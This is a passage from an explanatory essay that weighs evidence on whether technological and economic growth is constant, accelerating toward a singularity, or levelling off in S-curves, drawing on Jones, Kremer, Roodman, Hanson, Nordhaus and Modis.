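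With β at 2.7, if research effort stopped growing, technological growth would fall from 2% to 1% within 19 years and to about 0.3% within a century. Technology would then double over that century instead of rising more than sevenfold. A single large increase in effort would raise growth only temporarily. If the number of researchers doubled overnight and then went on growing at 5.3% a year, technological growth would jump from 2% to 4%, then fall to 2.7% after 13 years and 2.3% after 26. The level of technology would end up about 30% higher than it would have been without the increase.

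### Objections to the measures

Guzey and colleagues argue that the result for chips depends on what counts as an idea. If each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the same doubt about using percentage growth as the benchmark.

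Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose percentage growth because living standards have risen exponentially for over a century. That answer is enough for the question of whether growth is constant, because sustaining the percentage growth of chips took many more researchers, whatever counts as an idea. But the answer doesn't justify the broader claim in their title. Guzey and colleagues illustrate the difference with made-up figures for wheat. The number of researchers stays constant, and over 40 years growth in yields slows from 3% to 2% a year while the annual gain rises from 3 bushels an acre to 5.4. Research productivity therefore falls by a third when measured in percentage growth but rises by 80% when measured in bushels.

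The study also measures progress in different units, using percentage growth for chips and crops but added years for life expectancy, because life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to fit the past trend guarantees that research output looks constant, so the result depends only on the number of researchers. If growth in life expectancy is measured as a percentage, research productivity fell 1.9-fold between 1975 and 2006. If life expectancy grows as the logarithm of the number of ideas, productivity rose 1.2-fold. Bloom and colleagues reply that if even straight-line progress takes ever more researchers, exponential progress must be harder still.

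Of the measures in the study, only the transistor count grew exponentially, which weakens the claim that technology grows at a constant rate. Economists often treat total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital, as their best single measure of technology. Guzey and colleagues find that in the United States it has risen in a straight line since 1950, which means that its percentage growth rate has fallen.

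They also question how much the number of chip researchers grew. Counting only semiconductor research, as Bloom and colleagues do in one version, reduces the 18-fold increase to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining work had nothing to do with packing transistors more densely, that the typical researcher became a quarter as productive as talent moved into software, and that ageing companies became half as effective. With these adjustments, research productivity would be twice as high in 2014 as in 1971. But they don't directly measure any of these three effects, and they consider it implausible that the number of researchers required stayed constant. Their point about talent is fair, because adjusting for wages works only if pay reflects ability. In 1976 the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 22% more than the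 average man with a four-year degree.

Kurzweil could make a more damaging objection, which Guzey and colleagues also raise. A study of mechanical gears or vacuum tubes would have found ideas running out in each but missed the transistor. Falling research productivity within one technology is what his succession of S-curves predicts. Nicholas Bloom accepts that individual fields slow down and asks whether enough new ones appear to compensate. The study tests this with figures for the whole economy, which include new fields.

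Those figures rely on total factor productivity, which reflects much besides technology. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the transistor count of a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real output per person had doubled and the country had surely not lost technology. But measurement error would have to be enormous to explain a 41-fold fall in research productivity. If the figures for the 1930s were correct and measured growth in the 2000s was 1% a year, true growth would have to have been 41% a year to account for the fall. The size of β is therefore very uncertain, but a value of zero is hard to defend.

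### Forecasting the costs of many technologies

Another way to test a constant rate is to forecast with it. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used cost records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy sources, each covering between 10 and 39 years. They fitted a formula to the data before a chosen date and compared its predictions with what happened next. This method, called hindcasting, is a harder test than fitting a curve to data already seen.

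Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas. In a general version of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Goddard's law uses annual production instead. The other three were a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag and two combinations of the simpler laws. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. The economist William Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

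Moore's and Wright's laws did about equally well because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls exponentially at a rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/r, which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

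The same ambiguity appears in Jones's model. Once growth is steady, technology is proportional to E^(λ/β), so it looks like a function of time only because effort, E, grows steadily. If production stopped growing, Moore's law predicts that costs would keep falling at the same rate, whereas Wright's law predicts a slowdown. Nagy and colleagues had few technologies whose annual production fell much, so their data can't show which would be right. Steady improvement in the past therefore doesn't guarantee that improvement will stay steady once investment levels off.

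Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts can be trusted. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The model has one equation, in which y is the natural logarithm of cost:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change. The shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model are permanent, so a technology that has fallen behind its past trend is not expected to catch up, and the forecast applies the average rate starting from today's cost. Extending a straight line drawn through the logarithms of past costs assumes that the technology will return to the line. Starting from today's cost was more accurate on average than extending the line, particularly over the first few years.

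The rates range widely. The table gives some of their estimates, with the halving times they imply.

| Technology | Average yearly change in log cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | 12 years |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 35 years |

Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve in the same mathematical pattern as other technologies, but faster. Farmer and Lafond add that faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically.

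They made 6,391 hindcasts, each from only six years of data, for dates up to 20 years ahead. The model predicts that the average squared error should grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from getting the average rate slightly wrong, which matters more each year. With m = 5 and τ = 20 the terms are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the squared error comes from misjudging the rate. The actual errors grew almost exactly in this way, although they were larger than the simplest version of the model predicts. To match their size, Farmer and Lafond had to allow for shocks that tend to continue in the same direction the next year.

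Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used a longer history, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. If growth rates rose over time, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Their forecasts assumed a constant rate and showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, whereas acceleration would have made them fall faster. Both results favour a constant rate with random shocks, or even a slight slowdown, over Kurzweil's law as a general rule about technology.

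The test's 20-year hindcasts can't detect a slow rise in the growth rate, and Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over longer spans do find super-exponential improvement. Much of their data concerns chemicals, and they left out technologies that weren't clearly improving, such as nuclear power, whose cost in their data rose by about 14% a year. A steady rate is therefore a good default for a technology already known to be improving, but not for one chosen at random.

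### Signs of a singularity in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus asked what would show up in economic statistics if computers were about to make growth explode. The price of computing falls much faster than most prices, but this can speed up growth across the whole economy only if cheap information can replace other goods and inputs.

On the demand side, people would have to spend a growing share of their money on the goods that get cheaper fastest. If they spend a shrinking share instead, slow-moving sectors such as health care come to dominate the economy and slow its growth. On the supply side, computers and software would have to replace workers so easily that a shortage of labour no longer limits output. Capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, would then earn a growing share of income. Nordhaus checked these implications against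 US data.

| What an approaching singularity implies | Does it appear in the data? |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods with fast-falling prices | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Wage growth speeds up | No |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes |
| Computers and software become a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly |

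He concluded that the singularity was not near, because even the two favourable trends, when extrapolated, put it about a century away. Those trends are also weak evidence, since capital's share of income can rise for other reasons, such as companies gaining power over prices. The negative results are stronger evidence about the past than about the future, because his data end before the large language models of the 2020s, and because in Moravec's equations there is almost no sign of a singularity until a few years before it happens.

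Productivity growth is the most direct of these tests. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), US productivity rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984, or a little over 2% a year, but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019, or about 1.6% a year. The slowdown is sharper within the last 30 years, with a rise of 36% between 1990 and 2004 and 18% between 2005 and 2019, or just over 1% a year. The article claims that growth was always faster in the earlier of any two consecutive periods of equal length. That can't be quite right, since the article also describes a revival that began in the late 1990s, when computers and the internet spread through businesses. But the revival faded, and the figures show no sustained acceleration.

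The economist Robert Gordon, whom the article quotes, blamed the slowdown on the kind of innovation taking place. In 2012 he wrote that recent inventions had mostly been devices for entertainment and communication rather than machines that replaced human labour. By that reasoning, AI that can do people's work could raise productivity growth again, even if smartphones did not.

The slowdown is awkward for Kurzweil. In an essay discussed at Econlib (2005), the economist Arnold Kling reasoned that if the pace of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should too. Growth was 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, so it would be 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after, and productivity would increase sevenfold by 2025. Actual growth was far slower, though Kurzweil did not make this forecast himself. In the same discussion, the economist Barkley Rosser objected that more innovations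 need not bring more productivity if the returns to research are falling. This defence preserves Kurzweil's claim about innovation but concedes Jones's main point.

The slowdown is also a problem for a strictly constant rate, since productivity growth roughly halved between the two most recent periods. It is consistent with Jones's model, which predicts a constant rate only while research effort grows at a constant rate. But the cause can't be identified from the slowdown alone. Research effort may have grown more slowly, the difficulty of finding ideas may have risen faster than before, or the statistics may be wrong.

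### Do official statistics miss the gains?

Kurzweil takes the last of these positions. He argues that official statistics leave out much of what information technology provides, because they record what people pay rather than what they get. A new computer that costs the same as the old one but does far more may appear as little or no growth. US statisticians do adjust computer prices for quality, so this part of the argument applies only to improvements the adjustment misses.

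The argument is stronger for free services because they have no price to adjust. Guzey and colleagues, who don't share Kurzweil's wider theory, give an example in which Google earns $5 a month from a user who gets $500 worth of value from its search engine. The accounts would record 1% of the benefit. Wikipedia has over 60 times as many articles as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which stopped printing in 2012. But it may have lowered measured output, because the encyclopedia's sales counted towards output and Wikipedia has almost none. Information industries have remained at 4–5% of the US economy for 35 years, although people now spend far more time using their products.

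These omissions are real, and they could be large enough to account for the slowdown. For productivity to have grown as much between 2005 and 2019 as between 1990 and 2004, true output in 2019 would have had to be about 15% higher than the official figure. But earlier statistics also left out large benefits. People paid far less for antibiotics, clean water and electric light than those things were worth to them. Unmeasured gains can explain a slowdown only if they grew faster after 2005 than before, and examples from the internet alone don't show that.

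Hiding an acceleration would take a much larger measurement error. On Kling's reading of Kurzweil, productivity would have more than tripled between 2005 and 2019. True output in 2019 would then have been about 2.8 times the official figure, and nearly two thirds of what Americans produced would have been missing from the accounts.

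## The case for growth that would become infinite at a finite date

Jones's formula for steady growth takes the growth of research effort as given. For most of history, though, technology largely determined how many people were alive to have ideas. Better crops and tools fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas fed still more people. This loop makes the growth rate rise with the size of the population, and the equation for it reaches infinity at a finite date. Defenders of this view argue that the loop drove growth for thousands of years and that growth could become explosive again if something restored the loop.

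### How people and ideas feed each other

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived hyperbolic growth from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus. With a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less output than the last:

Y = A·P^α

Here Y is output, A is technology, P is population, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Income per person is Y/P, or A·P^(α − 1). Malthus held that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Income per person therefore stays near that level, and better technology eventually raises population instead. Population ends up proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). If α is 2/3, doubling A eventually supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

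The second assumption concerns ideas. Inventing the plough costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result, technology's growth rate is proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g·P

where g is each person's research output. Since population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology,

dP/dt = c·P², with c = g/(1 − α)

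This is the equation dx/dt = x^a with a = 2, apart from the constant. Its solution is P = 1/(c·(T − t)), which becomes infinite at t = T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 800 years, the next takes 400, and infinitely many doublings fit within 1,600 years.

The relevant population is everyone whose ideas can spread to one another, so the model doesn't predict that populous countries will be richer. Kremer points out that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use technology invented anywhere.

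The loop can survive even if ideas get harder to find. Putting Jones's research equation in place of the simple one makes the growth rate of population proportional to

P^(λ − β(1 − α))

where λ and β have the same meaning as in Jones's model. Growth is still hyperbolic as long as λ is greater than β(1 − α). With λ = 1 and α = 2/3, that holds for any β below 3. The figure of about 2.7 that follows from Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy would leave an exponent of 0.1, so population would follow dP/dt = P^1.1 and still become infinite. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with accelerating growth if each improvement in technology brings enough additional people. Jones and Kremer can agree on how hard ideas are to find. What matters is whether the number of people responds to technology.

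### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, had fitted this kind of curve more than 30 years earlier in *Doomsday*. They began with the S-curve that biologists use for animals such as fruit flies in milk bottles, whose population growth slows as they compete for food. They suggested that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at surviving, so they let the growth rate rise with population.

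To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

where N is the number of people. The typical error was about 7%. The exponent of 0.99 means that the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population, as in Kremer's simplest model. The equation becomes infinite 87% of the way through 2026, which is how the engineers arrived at Friday, 13 November. The exact day was presumably a joke, as Kremer thought, because their own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

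Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, using the evidence available to each, Charlemagne could have predicted the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, so their descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

The table compares their equation with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 are those Kremer used, and the later ones are recent estimates.

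| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades the world had more people than the equation predicted. The systems scientist Umpleby lists his 1987 *Science* article, subtitled "Still Ahead of Schedule", in *Papers on World Population*. The actual population fell below the prediction in the mid-1990s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday* (2026) gives a similar date of about 1993.

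The growth rate had fallen below the equation's about twenty years earlier. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, against 1.6% in the equation. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9%. In the 1980s population grew by 1.8% a year, against 2.4% in the equation, and in the 1990s by 1.5%, against 3.1%. The lead that population had built up by 1970 hid the change for two decades. Examining growth rates as well as levels can therefore reveal a break in such a trend sooner.

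People were having fewer children as they became richer, better educated and more likely to live in cities, which demographers call the demographic transition. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted to lower births deliberately, through a control system called a "peoplo-stat" that would halve the birth rate and hold families to just over two children. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, though no such system caused the fall. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

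Even if births had not fallen, the world's population could not have followed the curve to the end. The equation requires growth of more than 4% a year after 2002, which is about as fast as any country has ever grown by births alone.

The dates from such fits also depend on the data. Taagepera (2013), in *A world population growth model*, reports that a similar curve fits 1,500 years of population growth up to 1900 but reaches infinity around 2000. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used figures up to 2023 and got 2030. He finds that growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He also finds that population has departed from the curve this century, and his modified curve has a peak around 2030 instead of an infinity. That peak date is also doubtful, since United Nations demographers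 projected in 2024 that population would keep rising until the 2080s.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer tested the loop by checking whether the population growth rate in each of 37 periods between one million BC and 1990 depended on the population at the start of the period. If technology improved at a rate unrelated to population, there would be no connection. He found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and that population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. Using only the data after 200 BC gave nearly the same result, as did two of the three other sets of population estimates he tried. If the growth rate had kept rising in this proportion to population from 1960 on, population would become infinite in 2023.

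A rising population and a rising growth rate could both have some other cause, so Kremer also looked for places where population differed but technology could not spread. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, had separated several regions. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the largest region would have had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest. The table shows his estimates for about 1500, when European voyages were reconnecting the regions.

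| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians, by Kremer's account, lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the means of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population had no effect on technology, the probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would have been 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

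The ranking is the best evidence for the claim that more people produce more ideas, because it doesn't rely on fitting a curve to time. But it covers only five regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. It also supports the direction of the effect much better than the particular equation, because the numbers fit less well than the order. To match the population density of Europe, Asia and Africa in 1500, Kremer had to assume that population raised growth more than six times as strongly as in his estimates from world history. Even then, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of the true figure. He suggests that errors in the early population figures, differences in land quality or slow diffusion within regions may be responsible.

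### World output since 10,000 BC

After the demographic transition, population is a poor measure of what people can do, so later studies used world output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates going back to 10,000 BC. In simplified form, with y for output, his equation is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

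The constant s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for influences unrelated to the size of the economy, such as capital wearing out. Without the shocks and δ, the equation becomes dx/dt = x^a with a = 1 + B, so any B above zero leads to a singularity.

Roodman built shocks into his model of growth, using mathematics from finance, whereas earlier researchers had fitted a curve to the data and treated the gaps as errors. A plague or a bad century lowers output, which slows later growth, so one shock can delay everything that follows. The model gives a range of possible outcomes for each date, and most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of that range.

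His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. The median date at which projected output becomes infinite is 2047. Under the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69, assuming the equation is right and will continue to hold.

Recent growth casts doubt on that assumption. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Without the shocks and δ, an economy growing at that rate with B = 0.55 would reach infinity around 2070. Reaching it in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. In the model, growth depends on the size of the economy, and an economy as large as today's should be growing considerably faster than it is.

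Roodman doesn't take the prediction of infinite output literally, since it would break the laws of physics. He thinks the result may mean that output will still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy could collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries.

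He also argues that constant growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard growth models, if technology, capital and population all respond to output, growth is almost never steady unless the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. Jones assumes this for population, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at a fairly steady rate. In Jones's defence, the share of people doing research rose over the same period. That can explain steady growth for a while, but it makes the steadiness look more like a coincidence than a law.

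### A sequence of exponential modes

Growth can also accelerate in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a small number of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. His preferred version uses three curves, with each new way of making a living eventually outgrowing the one before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate |
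|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The late date for industry reflects a slow transition in which the old and new modes support each other. The average error of this model is 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. However, 2004 passed without the infinite growth that the hyperbola projected.

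Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If another growth mode brings a similar speedup, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson dates the change by assuming that the industrial mode will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. One way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075 and another gives 1976 or 1996, so the method is a weak guide to timing.

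To test his models, Hanson fitted them only to data up to 1900. A version with four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth. More recent growth has also been slower than the three-mode version implies. Its doubling time should be falling from about 15 years towards 6.3, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

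In this model, growth stays finite while a mode lasts. A singularity would require an endless series of modes, each arriving sooner than the last. Hanson considers that unreasonable to expect, though he thinks one more mode is possible. His data therefore support past acceleration without requiring a singularity. They also suggest that the date of any future acceleration is much harder to predict than it would be if growth followed a smooth hyperbola.

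### Garfinkel's objection and the replies

The value of these fits as evidence depends on the accuracy of the early figures. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, objected that those figures are largely guesses and that a single jump, the Industrial Revolution, may explain why a hyperbola seems to fit. If growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years and then sped up once, there may not have been a continuous feedback that could resume in the future.

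The studies also share much of their evidence. Kremer's main source for population between 10,000 BC and 1900 was a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Brad De Long used the same atlas to construct the world output series that Hanson adopted, as Hanson (2000) explains in a later version of his paper. De Long had no early records of income, so he estimated it from population growth, using a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950. The output figures for ancient times are therefore mostly derived from population figures, so a similar pattern in both is not independent confirmation.

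Taken at face value, Kremer's population estimates for 1000 BC to 1600 do not fit a growth rate proportional to population. World population grew from about 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, or 0.12% a year. It grew by only 0.04% a year over the next thousand years, and by 0.12% again between 1000 and 1600. The population in 1600 was 545 million, about eleven times that of 1000 BC, so the growth rate should also have risen about elevenfold, but it hardly changed. Kremer reports a steady rise in the growth rate, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600, but the first average includes several thousand years of very slow growth at the start of farming.

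Kremer attributes the weak periods to disasters. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, and China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the century of the Mongol conquests. Such shocks can hide a trend for centuries, but they can also make it impossible to tell whether a trend existed.

In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to output (B = 1). A singularity needs only a B above zero, so rejecting B = 1 does not contradict Roodman's estimate of 0.55. He also defended Kremer's statistics. Any curve can be made to "fit" if its errors can take any form, but long runs of errors in the same direction show that the model is wrong, and Kremer had checked for them.

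On the main point, however, Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes. When he fitted his model to data from 10,000 BC to 1700, output in 1820 was surprisingly high, with a probability of about 10% under the model. He gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past, but he didn't think this made future acceleration unlikely, because Hanson's episodes suggest another jump. Another participant, who favoured continuous growth, agreed that the data can't show whether growth was already speeding up much before the Industrial Revolution.

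*Does economic history point toward a singularity*, by Garfinkel, suggests that growth in each earlier era was probably irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. He prefers this account to a hyperbola or a neat series of exponentials. Defenders of simpler models answer that a more complex description needs more evidence, because it could have fit many other histories as well. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

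That seems a fair description of the record. Growth is far faster now than in 10,000 BC, even allowing for errors in the figures, so the rate cannot have been constant over that whole span. But the objection removes most of the support for any particular exponent, and therefore for any particular date. Other researchers have fitted hyperbolas to lists of evolutionary milestones, but the choice of milestones adds further doubt.

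### Cities and the need for ever faster innovation

Modern cities offer evidence that doesn't rely on guesses about antiquity. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and three colleagues compared cities of different sizes in the United States, Europe and China. Total wages in US cities rose as population to the power 1.12 and new patents as population to the power 1.27, so a city twice as large had about 9% higher wages and 21% more patents per person. Infrastructure such as roads increased more slowly than population, with an exponent of about 0.8.

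Bettencourt, West and colleagues then supposed that a city spends its output on maintaining the people it has and adding new ones. With an exponent of 1.15 for output,

dN/dt = a·N^1.15 − b·N

where N is the city's population, a sets how much growth its output can pay for, and b is the cost of upkeep. If output exceeds upkeep at the start, N becomes infinite at a finite date. An exponent below 1 would instead produce growth that levels off.

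No city has unlimited resources, so each must stagnate or collapse before that date unless a major innovation changes a and b and starts a new cycle. The new cycle begins with a larger population, so its own singularity arrives after a shorter time. When upkeep is small, a city ten times as large reaches its singularity in about 71% of the time. Continued growth therefore needs major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals. This study gives no date for the world, unlike the studies of world population, because the timing depends on each city's size and when its last innovation came.

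The result resembles Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, in which new paradigms arrive faster because technology makes them easier to create. In the model of cities, however, they have to arrive faster to prevent a collapse, and nothing in the equations ensures that they will.

The comparison between cities is good evidence that people produce more when many of them live close together, but weaker evidence that growth accelerates. Big cities attract talented people from smaller ones, which raises output per person in one place without raising it for the world. The measured exponents also depend partly on where researchers draw the cities' boundaries. And a city that becomes richer can grow by attracting migrants, whereas the world's population can grow only through births and longer lives.

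### Why fewer births broke the loop

In this loop, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. Defenders of the hyperbolic view say that only the last link failed in the twentieth century. Roodman, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, writes that for most of history, better ways of growing food led to larger populations with little improvement in living standards. That pattern has reversed in the last century or so, as women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen.

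Kremer's full model produces this reversal. Population can't adjust instantly to better technology, because people can only have children so fast. As technology grows faster, it eventually outpaces population, and income per person begins to rise. Kremer then assumes, in line with studies of fertility, that population growth increases with income among the poor but decreases with it above a certain level. Parents with higher wages lose more income when they take time away from work, and they may choose to spend more on educating each child. Once average income passes that level, population growth slows, so rising income ends hyperbolic growth in this model without famine or overcrowding.

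This explanation has merit because it identifies the link that broke and gives a reason, and births did fall as incomes rose. But Kremer was writing in 1993, after population growth had been slowing for two decades, so he was explaining a known fact. The engineers who made the forecast in 1960 had not expected population growth to slow by itself.

Without the third link, the model behaves like Jones's, and technology can grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing. A rich society can still turn extra output into machines, but machines such as tractors and looms don't do research. The loop would close again only if extra output could also produce more researchers, for example AI systems that do research.

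## The case that growth levels off in an S-curve

World population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1970s, and its growth since then looks more like an S-curve. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, thinks all growth in nature and society levels off this way. He has argued since 2002 that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of an S-curve for an exponential, and that the pace of change is already close to its peak.

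### Growth as a natural law

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains the S-curve by a law that growth is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still to come. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows slowly at first because there are few parents, and slowly at the end because little grass is left. Sales of a new product follow the same course, because each buyer attracts others until most people who want the product have it. This law is the logistic equation, which gives almost exactly exponential growth far below its ceiling.

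Modis (2006) argues in *The Singularity Myth* that an exponential is only the first part of a natural law of growth, and writes that "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential". He notes that Kurzweil criticizes people who extend straight lines into the future, and accuses him of doing the same on logarithmic paper.

S-curves have sometimes forecast well. Modis fitted one to US data on AIDS up to 1988, when the disease was spreading exponentially and some people feared for the survival of the species. His forecast was that AIDS would level off in the late 1990s at 2.3% of all deaths. The actual share had stopped rising by 1995, near that level.

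His forecast for the internet did much worse. He put the ceiling at 72% of the US population, and expected the share of people online outside the US and the European Union to rise from 18% to only 33% in ten years, followed by a lull. Growth continued instead, and about two thirds of the world's people are now online. Both forecasts used the same equation, but the ceiling has to be estimated, and estimates from early data are often too low.

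### How much growth remains after a "knee"

Modis agrees that an exponential has no real knee, but he defines one by assuming that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The knee is then the point where the S-curve starts to fall visibly short of the exponential. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds it by a proportion p/(1 − p). The gap is 11% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 13%, and 100% when p is 50%.

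In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis thinks nobody could overlook a 15% gap between an S-curve and an exponential, so a trend that still looks exponential can have reached at most about 13% of its ceiling. He sets a lower limit by comparing a technology to a tree. A seedling below 10% of its final height is still vulnerable to rabbits, and he reasons that a technology below 10% of its final level can't have a serious impact on society. He concludes that any trend now at the knee of its curve will grow by a further factor of 7 to 10, which he considers no cause for alarm.

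The 13% figure sets only a minimum for the remaining growth, because a trend that shows no slowdown may have reached 13% of its ceiling, or 1%, or a millionth. The claim that only a factor of ten remains depends entirely on the comparison with seedlings.

Computer chips are a clear counterexample to the seedling rule. In 1982, when a leading chip had 134,000 transistors, personal computers were already changing offices. The rule would therefore have put the ceiling at 1.3 million transistors at most, but Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which Modis marked on his own chart, had about 3 billion.

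Modis supports the rule with historical cases, but the results depend on where he places the knee. For the population explosion, the knee was at 8% of the ceiling if it began in the middle of the seventeenth century and at 28% if it began in 1950. For US oil he chose the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, and got 7%. For Moore's law he took the present as the knee and derived the ceiling from Gordon Moore's guesses about how many more doublings were possible. Five doublings gave 3% in 2006, and three gave 12.5% in 2012. This method assumes the ceiling instead of finding it, and the guess of three doublings was too low. Three doublings from the Poulson chip would be about 25 billion transistors, and Apple's M1 Max laptop chip had 57 billion by 2021.

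In 2006 Modis used a looser limit, allowing growth by a factor of up to 100 after the knee. On Kurzweil's trend, supercomputers would reach 6 × 10^23 calculations per second in 2045. Modis applied his limit and concluded that they could never exceed 10^25, whereas Kurzweil's figure was 10^50. By 2012 Modis relied mainly on a different argument, that people would stop wanting faster computers, just as they no longer want thinner pocket calculators. That may happen one day, but so far people have responded to cheaper computing by buying more of it.

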